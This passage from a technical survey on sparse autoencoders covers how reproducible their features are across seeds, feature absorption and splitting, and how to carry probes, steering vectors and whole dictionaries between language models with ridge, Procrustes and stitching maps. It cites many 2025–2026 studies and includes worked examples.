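A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that would reappear half the time from one that would almost never reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. They then took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. Their estimate of the probability that latent $i$ reappears is

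$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is 95, $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction in the anchor, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the $k$-th of the other SAEs. The bracketed term is 1 if the best match in that SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 57 of the 95 SAEs has $\hat{p} = 0.6$.

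The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). Roughly half of the latents were stable (the paper gives 52 per cent in one place and 45 in another), and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable. Training for ten times as long, on 10 billion tokens, left about 8 per cent unstable.

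When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable, yet automatically written labels could still score well. A good label score therefore doesn't prove that a second training run would find the same latent.

They agree with Paulo and Belrose that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. In a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents, 81 per cent of latents were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable, but it explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE (0.83 compared with 0.89). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M. TopK and a close variant were the most consistent of the seven designs they compared, and the average cosine between matched TopK latents was about 0.80. They had tuned each design for consistency, and their ReLU SAEs had more latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average. The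 other two comparisons used GPT-2, so the ranking may depend on the model as well as on the tuning.

### Why 30 per cent and 75 per cent are not rival estimates

The figures of 30 per cent and 0.75 look like conflicting answers to one question. They are at least the same kind of quantity, because averaging $\hat{p}$ over all latents gives the share that have a match in a typical other run. But the two teams used different criteria on very different SAEs:

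| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | A feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Average share with a match | 30% | About 75% |

If a latent's best match has a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an encoder cosine of 0.5, Gerasimov and colleagues would count it, but Paulo and Belrose would not. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser measure, "fraction paired", and a stricter one, "shared features". Dictionary size also matters, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Whether the pairing is one-to-one hardly matters, because both teams tried it both ways and got nearly the same matches.

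Both figures may somewhat overestimate how well an independent team could reproduce a dictionary, because both teams trained every SAE on data in the same order. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expect a shared order to make matches easier to find. They also used a shared order in their own experiments and have not tested different orders.

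### What the unstable latents contribute

If unstable latents mattered as much as stable ones, a catalogue restricted to stable latents would leave out a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether they do by setting some latents to zero and measuring the damage. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so removing equal numbers would be an unfair comparison. They therefore removed four times as many unstable latents in one condition as stable latents in the other, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency, since $4 \times 0.18$ is 0.72.

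They measured how much the explained variance dropped when the SAE rebuilt activations without the removed latents. They also replaced GPT-2's real activation at layer 7 with the damaged reconstruction, ran the later layers, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On both measures, removing the unstable latents did little harm, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more. The stable latents evidently carry most of what the SAE captures and most of what GPT-2 needs for its predictions.

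The labels of the two groups also differ. Typical unstable latents respond to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones respond to phrases such as "no longer" or to groups of related words. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones. When the researchers gave GPT-5 only the labels, it correctly sorted 88 out of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

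This is encouraging for reuse, but the masking test measures average damage on ordinary web text. A latent that matters a lot on one token in a million would barely change the average. Rare latents are also the least consistent. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. A feature for an unusual kind of deception could therefore be important but hard to find again.

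### Two descriptions of one plane

An unstable latent could be an accident of training, or it could belong to a region of activation space that each SAE covers with different directions. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane form a basis for it, meaning their combinations can produce every vector in the plane, so a plane has infinitely many bases. An SAE needs at least three directions to cover a whole plane because its activations can't be negative.

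Suppose one SAE has latents at angles of 0°, 120° and 240° in a certain plane, and a second SAE has latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. The activation $(1.5, 0.87)$ is twice the first SAE's direction at 0° plus once its direction at 120°:

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(-0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).$$

It is also twice the second SAE's direction at 60° plus once its direction at 300°:

$$2\,(0.5, 0.87) + 1\,(0.5, -0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).$$

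Each SAE reconstructs the activation exactly with two active latents, so the training loss doesn't favor either. But every direction in one is at least 60° from every direction in the other, so the highest cosine between them is 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so all six latents would count as unmatched, even though both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the plane contains definite features. They made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of these had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the region they covered was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

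The difference has a mathematical explanation. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which two TopK SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The theorem assumes that there is enough varied data and that no two sparse combinations of latents produce the same activation. Twenty features in one plane violate the second condition because many different combinations of them give the same vector.

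In GPT-2 the evidence is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. However, by their measure, the unstable latents occupy the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. A region of 450 dimensions is too large to label usefully. The result makes it plausible that many unstable latents are alternative bases for smaller shared subspaces, but the researchers don't claim that all of them are.

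On the same picture, a stable latent in a crowded region might pass the threshold of 0.7 just because some direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this in SAEs of Pythia-70m by comparing activations on the same text. Stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median of 0.03 or less. Most of the best matches therefore respond to the same tokens as well as lying nearby. Lim and colleagues did not test whether they also have the same effect on the model's output.

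### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries also differ in how finely they split features. One SAE may have a single latent for "mathematics" where another has separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting is usually manageable, because both labels are correct and someone looking for "starts with L" can use the two latents together.

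Absorption is harder to notice. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for whatever else the model represents about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then $g + s$. An SAE with latents for $g$ and $s$ needs both to reconstruct it. An SAE with latents for $g$ and $g + s$ needs only the second, so the pressure to keep few latents active favours this version. But the latent for $g$ must then be zero on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include $g$ twice. That latent therefore responds to words starting with S, except "short".

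Chanin and colleagues found this case in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. A latent that seemed to detect an initial S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word itself was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when the model was asked for the word's first letter. Removing everything in the latent except its S component had no significant effect.

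They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of an S latent that is active on 95 per cent of the right tokens but misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. A list of the tokens that activate a latent most strongly won't reveal these gaps. Anyone who used such a latent to monitor for deceptive behaviour could miss the cases that a narrower latent had absorbed, and the next SAE might have different gaps.

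Absorption is probably not the main reason why training runs with different seeds find different features. Letting more latents be active reduces absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduces the overlap between the features found with different seeds.

### No canonical dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that making an SAE larger does not lead it to the right set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The disagreement between seeds already counts against uniqueness. The researchers tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

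To test whether smaller SAEs are complete, researchers added latents from a larger SAE of GPT-2 to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and they could swap it for its counterparts there. They found both kinds of latent. As an example of new information, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Smaller SAEs therefore lack some of the information in larger ones, rather than just representing it more coarsely.

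The latents in larger SAEs are less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and describe the same input with one, which is sparser but hides that colour and shape are separate features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E.

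The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts don't fully account for the Einstein latent. The breakdown also comes from an SAE with its own size and sparsity setting. It shows that "Einstein" need not be a basic unit, but it doesn't establish what the basic units are. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

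Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes can produce different lists of features from the same model. One list may include "Einstein" where the other has "scientist" and "Germany", and neither is wrong. A comparison between an old model and a new one is therefore easier to interpret if their SAEs have the same design, size and sparsity.

### Choosing what to carry forward

Latents that recur across seeds are the better candidates for reuse. They account for most of the reconstruction, and if one is missing from a new dictionary, the SAE is less likely to be the reason. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from them by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. A modest number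 of source SAEs was enough, though training even a few takes several times the compute of training one.

Lim and colleagues predict which latents are stable with less computation, using six statistics of a single SAE. The most informative statistic is how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. Given one stable and one unstable latent at random, their method ranks the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a ranking by frequency alone. They also transferred the prediction rule, though not the latents themselves, from Pythia-70m to GPT-2, where it reached 77 per cent after they rescaled the statistics.

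Sometimes the thing to carry forward is a subspace. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the names of the weekdays as points around a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture such a shape. A small group of latents can span all of it, or each latent can cover one stretch. Two SAEs might divide the loop differently, and comparing them latent by latent would then find few matches. Both SAEs would still support a record of the plane containing the loop and each day's position in it.

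Grouping unstable latents does not always reveal a stable subspace. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. For each of several protein motifs, the researchers selected up to eight latents per SAE whose activity best tracked the motif, then compared the subspaces these groups spanned. The subspaces overlapped little across seeds, although the measure did detect a shared subspace when the researchers planted one. They tried only one way of grouping the latents, so another might have found more overlap.

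A feature that is stable within one model may also be absent from the next. Suppose GPT-2 has a direction for an odd string that its tokeniser treats as a single token. All 96 SAEs might find that direction, but a successor with a different tokeniser would not need it. Only a comparison between different models, like the matching of Pythia with Mamba, can rule this out. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents are much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer of GPT-2, but both layers belong to the same model, and the residual stream passes directly from one to the other.

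## Carrying a feature into another model with a linear map

The comparisons so far require an SAE for each model. With a linear map, only the old model needs one. If a researcher can translate the old model's activations into the new model's coordinates, any direction found in the old model gives a direction to try in the new one, without new labels. McCann's rotations were maps of this kind, but they linked copies of one small model that differed only in random seed, and a real successor differs from its predecessor in other ways too.

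### Fitting the map on shared text

Let A be the model whose features are known and B the new one. The researcher picks a layer in each, runs both models on the same unlabelled text, and collects pairs of activations, $a_t$ from A and $b_t$ from B. The researcher then uses least squares to find the matrix $M$ and offset $c$ that minimize the average squared distance between $Ma_t + c$ and $b_t$. $M$ has a row for each dimension of B's layer and a column for each dimension of A's, so the two layers can have different widths.

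If the models share a tokeniser, their tokens already match one to one. If not, the researcher can use the method in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which pairs each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. Many studies avoid the problem by using only the last token of each text. The texts can also be in different languages. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, linked separately trained English and German models by pairing sentences with their translations.

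Such maps have many free parameters. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) describes least-squares maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries (about four million), fitted on 128 texts. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many matrices fit the training pairs exactly. For each mapped activation, the researchers found the closest of 32 held-out activations in the other model. It came from the right text 70 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by chance, and a map between Mamba and a transformer did best. But telling 32 texts apart is an easy test, and a map could pass it while misplacing many features.

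Ridge regression chooses among them by adding a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_{M,\,c}\ \sum_t \lVert b_t - Ma_t - c\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by testing the map on held-out text. Along directions in which A's activations vary a lot, the data determine the map. Along directions in which they hardly vary, the penalty shrinks it towards zero.

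Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect a good linear map to exist. Suppose both models use the same features with the same strengths, combined in a long vector $u$, and that A stores $P_A u$ while B stores $P_B u$. Ignoring offsets, the map is $M = P_B P_A^{+}$, where the pseudoinverse $P_A^{+}$ recovers $u$ from A's activation and $P_B$ then gives B's activation. This is exact only if A keeps everything about $u$ that B keeps. A smaller predecessor probably doesn't, so the argument supports an approximate map at best, and Bello and colleagues propose only an approximate one.

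A stricter option is to allow only rotations (and reflections), which preserve all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has a direct solution. After subtracting each model's average activation, the researcher adds up the matrices $b_t a_t^\top$ and takes the singular value decomposition of the sum, $USV^\top$. This splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Dropping the stretch leaves

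$$Q = UV^\top.$$

If the widths differ, $Q$ can preserve lengths only within a subspace of the wider model.

### Steering directions and probes move by different rules

A steering direction is a change to an activation. If A's activation moves from $a$ to $a + \delta$, its image in B moves from $Ma + c$ to $Ma + M\delta + c$. The offset cancels, so the carried steering direction is

$$\delta_B = M\delta.$$

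A probe $w$ turns an activation into a score, $w^\top a$, and the aim is to get the same score from B's activation. This requires a map in the other direction, $a \approx Nb + k$, which the researcher fits in the same way. Substituting it gives

$$w^\top a \approx w^\top(Nb + k) = (N^\top w)^\top b + w^\top k.$$

The last term is a constant, so it only shifts the threshold. The carried probe is therefore $w_B = N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old probe. $N$ is not the inverse of $M$, and $M$ has no inverse when the models' widths differ.

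In a small example without noise or offsets, $N$ is the inverse, and the two rules give clearly different answers. Let $b = Ma$ with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose A represents chess along $(1, 0)$ and French along $(0, 1)$. As a steering direction, $(1, 0)$ becomes $M(1, 0) = (2, 1)$. As a probe, it becomes $N^\top(1, 0) = (0.5, 0)$. The activation $a = (3, 4)$, which has chess at strength 3, becomes $b = (6, 7)$. Applying the carried probe to $b$ gives $0.5 \times 6 = 3$, the correct strength for chess.

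Using $(2, 1)$ as a probe would give $2 \times 6 + 7 = 19$. In general, it would give five times the chess strength plus the French strength, so French text would raise the chess score. Adding the probe $(0.5, 0)$ to B's activation would also be a mistake, because it corresponds to adding $N(0.5, 0) = (0.25, -0.25)$ to A's, which increases chess but reduces French by the same amount.

Under a rotation, the two rules agree because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. With $N = Q^\top$, the carried probe is $(Q^\top)^\top w = Qw$, which is also what the steering rule gives. For example, a quarter turn takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ under both rules.

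Bello and colleagues departed from these rules by adding the offset $c$ to their carried steering vectors, which shifts every concept's vector by the same amount in the same direction. Their vectors, carried from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, still had effects similar to those of the target's own vectors on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, so the offset may have been small compared with the carried vectors.

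### How far a rotation is enough

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared a rotation with a ridge map across 17 language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted both maps on 6,000 words and used them to carry the directions for 300 other words between models of different families. They then steered the target model with each carried direction and compared the effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target's own direction, since steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than an unrelated word. The correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the ridge map in the middle layers, and 0.72 and 0.78 in late layers. In both cases, the rotation's correlation was about 92 per cent of the ridge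 map's.

The design of transformers explains part of this. Most rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Later matrices can undo a rotation of the stream, but they can't undo a stretch along one axis, because the stretch changes how much the rescaling shrinks everything else. The angles between directions within one model are therefore not arbitrary. The rescaling doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both learn the same relations among concepts, and leave testing this to later work. Most of the ridge map's advantage comes from stretching. A rotation combined with rescaling based on each model's own pattern of variation reached 0.84 and 0.77.

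More flexible maps can do worse than a rotation. Zhou and colleagues compared a rotation with an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) and a small neural network. Both alternatives had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but were worse at finding the translation of a given sentence. The German model could also use rotated activations from the English model. When the researchers inserted one during a question about a country's capital, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Puri and colleagues also got their best steering results with Procrustes, which scored 5.6 points below the target model's own vectors on their measure of faithfulness.

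### Stitching two sizes of one model together

Model stitching tests a map by running the first layers of one model, translating the activations with the map, and passing the result through the later layers of the other model. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) writes the stitched model as $g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$, which applies the layers of $f$ up to $i$, then the map $T$, then the layers of $g$ after $j$. If the output remains good, the map preserves what the later layers use.

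Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family. They trained the maps in both directions together, minimising

$$\lVert Ma + c - b\rVert^2 + \lVert Nb + k - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert N(Ma + c) + k - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert M(Nb + k) + c - b\rVert^2,$$

with each squared error averaged over the dimensions. The first two terms make each map accurate. The last two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point, and the researchers set their weight $\alpha$ to 1. The training text was 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages.

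They then measured how well the stitched models predict the next token, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

| Models (A and B) | A alone | B alone | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. In the other five cases, the stitched model does worse than either model alone, so the translation itself also loses information. For Gemma, the loss when the computation starts in A is 0.92 higher than B's own, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

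Round trips raised the loss much less than one-way trips did, but they are weaker evidence that the two models share features. The training loss rewards round trips directly, and the maps can lower it by storing information in a form that the intermediate model doesn't use. Going from A to B and back raised A's loss by less than 1 per cent in all three pairs, and the opposite round trip raised B's by 1.4 to 13 per cent. For Pythia, going from the larger model to the smaller one raised the loss by 17 per cent over the smaller model's own, while returning to the larger one raised it by only 4.7 per cent over its own.

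### Carrying a whole sparse autoencoder

An SAE combines both kinds of direction. Each encoder row is a probe, which measures how active a latent should be, and each decoder column is a direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. To use A's SAE on B, Chen and colleagues translate B's activation into A's space, apply the SAE and translate the result back. Multiplying out these steps gives a new SAE that works directly on B:

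$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}N, \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}k + b_{enc},$$
$$W'_{dec} = MW_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = Mb_{dec} + c.$$

The encoder rows move by the probe rule and the decoder columns by the steering rule. The offsets affect only the biases.

Without further training, the carried SAEs were mediocre. Explained variance fell from 0.83 on the original model to 0.48 on the new one for Pythia, from 0.89 to 0.61 for GPT-2, and from 0.79 to 0.58 for Gemma. McCann's rotated SAEs did much better, but they were carried between copies of the same size.

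The difference in size imposes a limit that no amount of fitting can remove. $N$ has only as many rows as A has dimensions. If A has two dimensions and B has three, for example, $N$ might be

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which ignores the third coordinate. If B represents chess along $(0, 0, 1)$, no carried latent responds to it. Any other choice of $N$ would also have at least one such blind direction. The carried decoder has the same problem, since its columns can span at most two of the three dimensions. Adding latents to the old SAE doesn't help.

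GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so a dictionary carried from small to medium misses at least 256 directions in medium's activations. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it misses at least 1,280 of 3,584, more than a third. This rank limit becomes more serious the wider the successor is. A feature that lies partly in the missed directions still registers, but more weakly. The number of missed directions doesn't determine how much variance is lost, because activations vary more along some directions than others. Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as only a partial explanation for the poor reconstructions.

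Further training can remove the limit because it can change every weight. Chen and colleagues used the carried SAE as the starting point for a new one on Pythia-160M. The new SAE needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one with a random start to explain around 90 per cent of the variance. This includes the computation for the maps, about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full SAE training run. The decoder directions also ended closer to their starting points than those of the SAE with a random start, which suggests that many carried latents were already near a useful position.

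The method saves computation only if an SAE for the small model already exists. Training one took $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than the $6 \times 10^{16}$ saved by halving the computation for a full run. The comparison also assumes that both models' activations are already stored, and for very small dictionaries the maps take more computation than they save. The head start may not last, because in rough fits to the results for both Pythia and GPT-2, reconstruction error fell more slowly with extra computation when training started from the carried features than when it started from random values.

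### Some features transfer much better than others

An average over a whole dictionary can hide large differences between features. Chen and colleagues also carried steering vectors for 20 European languages between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each language they took the difference between the average activation on its tokens and on English ones, using 100 translated sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then measured how often steering made the model answer English prompts in that language. These are some of the results, as percentages of responses:

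| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

The German vector works almost perfectly in both directions, while the Czech one hardly works at all. In French, the carried vector looks far better than the 9B model's own, which mostly failed, for reasons that Chen and colleagues don't explain. Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors succeeded 32 per cent of the time and the carried ones 22 per cent, but these averages are misleading because few individual languages are near either one.

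Languages that were more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better, and the maps may have had too little Czech to learn from. A similar lack of relevant training data may explain why carried vectors meant to make chat models follow formatting instructions worked poorly. Chen and colleagues took those vectors from the end of the prompt, next to special chat tokens that rarely appear in web text.

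They also asked whether features of grammar transfer better than features of meaning. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, as in "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active somewhere in every version and semantic otherwise. For example, a latent for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic. They compared each latent before and after transfer by multiplying its activation by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token, then correlating the product between the two models.

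For GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic latents transferred very well and many others poorly. The sorting into structural and semantic is crude, because a rewrite may keep some of the original meaning. The correlation also doesn't prove that the latents have the same causal role. But a feature for deception would be semantic, so a map's average success is weak evidence about whether that feature will transfer.

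A feature can also keep its old role and gain a new one. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head in a later layer. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head, but it also made another head more active. Someone who checked only the first effect would wrongly conclude that the latent's role had not changed.

### Probes and steering between model families

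Models of different sizes from the same family are a favourable case for transfer, because they share a tokeniser and much of their training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all from different developers. They fitted ridge maps both ways between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. With six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, there were twelve cases.

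Steering and detection used different directions. The steering direction was the difference between the average activation with the concept and without it. The probe used the same difference but gave less weight to directions that vary widely among examples of the same class. Within each model, the best probe was not the best steering direction. In an extreme case, the plain difference in Gemma barely detected either concept but still steered the model.

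They scored probes by AUROC, which measures how often a probe ranks a text that has the concept above one that lacks it. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtracted 0.5 before comparing a carried probe with the target's own. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the carried one 0.89, the carried probe has $0.39/0.46$, or 85 per cent, of the target probe's advantage over guessing. For steering, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, then compared how much the model's preferences changed.

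Probes carried into another model kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Steering directions carried the same way kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to count keeping at least 80 per cent as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Two showed strong sharing for both uses, and only one showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering.

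Even the result of 11 out of 12 is weaker than it sounds, because the target's own probes scored close to the maximum AUROC, where losing considerable separation between the classes barely changes the score. The carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the separation, and by that measure they beat steering in nine cases. The twelve cases also share three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

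The evidence that the two transfer rules matter is much clearer. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept between −10 and 17 per cent of their above-chance performance, compared with 86 to 91 per cent under the probe rule. Steering directions from Gemma kept 62 to 81 per cent under the steering rule and between −13 and 7 per cent under the probe rule, and the steering rule did better in all twelve cases.

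They also tried carrying probes across with a Procrustes rotation. It did about as well as the ridge maps in ten cases but worse when carrying sentiment probes into Gemma, where it kept 57 and 76 per cent, compared with 86 and 91 for the ridge maps. They didn't try steering with the rotation, so we can't tell from these results whether Murphy and Brostow's 92 per cent holds for truthfulness or sentiment.

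A direction carried into another model can steer that model even if it doesn't resemble the model's own direction for the same feature. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, yet they produced 72 and 70 per cent of its steering effect. Comparing the directions alone would have suggested that the feature had not transferred.

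Transfer may work less well between other models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral and FLAN-T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. For the three pairs without FLAN-T5, a learned projection identified the matching activation 45 to 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers injected projected activations into a model as it generated text, the results depended on the architecture, and the researchers concluded that such transfer is not universal.

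### The fitting text has to cover the feature

Some transfers may fail because of the map rather than the models. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A poor result could therefore mean that B lacks the feature or that the map was fitted without the right data.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, separated these explanations by changing the fitting text. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested all 110 ordered pairs. One of the directions they carried scores possible answers by how correct they are. They computed it in model A as the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. They then carried it into model B and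 measured how much of the accuracy gain from B's own direction it achieved.

With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the carried direction achieved 77 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 16 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. These figures rose to 98 and 88 per cent when the researchers added unlabelled text from 200 questions per test, with each question followed by a possible answer. Adding unlabelled reviews likewise raised the accuracy of a carried sentiment probe from 81.7 to 89.6 per cent, about the same as the 89.5 per cent achieved by the target model's own probe.

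The original fitting text already included 600 ARC questions, but without answers. The direction is applied to the activation at the end of an answer, so covering the right topic wasn't enough. A map fitted only on mathematics problems did far worse, lowering the sentiment probe's accuracy to 57.5 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

Ridge regression shrinks the fitted map most along directions in which the fitting data vary least. If model B's activations depend linearly on model A's, the regression recovers a fraction $e/(e + \lambda)$ of the true map along a direction in A's activation space, where $e$ is the data's total squared variation along that direction and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. The fraction is 0.9 when $e = 9\lambda$ and 0.1 when $e = \lambda/9$. Armstrong and colleagues define a feature's coverage score as the length of its direction after this shrinkage, divided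 by its original length. A feature with equal parts in these two example directions would score $\sqrt{(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2}$, or about 0.64.

The score requires only A's activations, the feature's direction and $\lambda$, so a researcher can calculate it before testing anything in B. In more than 16,000 runs, the score tracked how well directions transferred. A failed transfer is better evidence that B represents the feature differently if coverage is high, but reveals little about B if coverage is low. Coverage may have been low for Chen and colleagues' Czech results, though nobody has calculated the score for them.

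Text of the same kind from other datasets also helped, raising the results to 82 per cent for TruthfulQA and 73 per cent for ARC. Adding the right text is easy for answers or film reviews, but it would be harder for a feature active only in rare situations, because someone would first have to write or find examples of them.

### Which layers to pair

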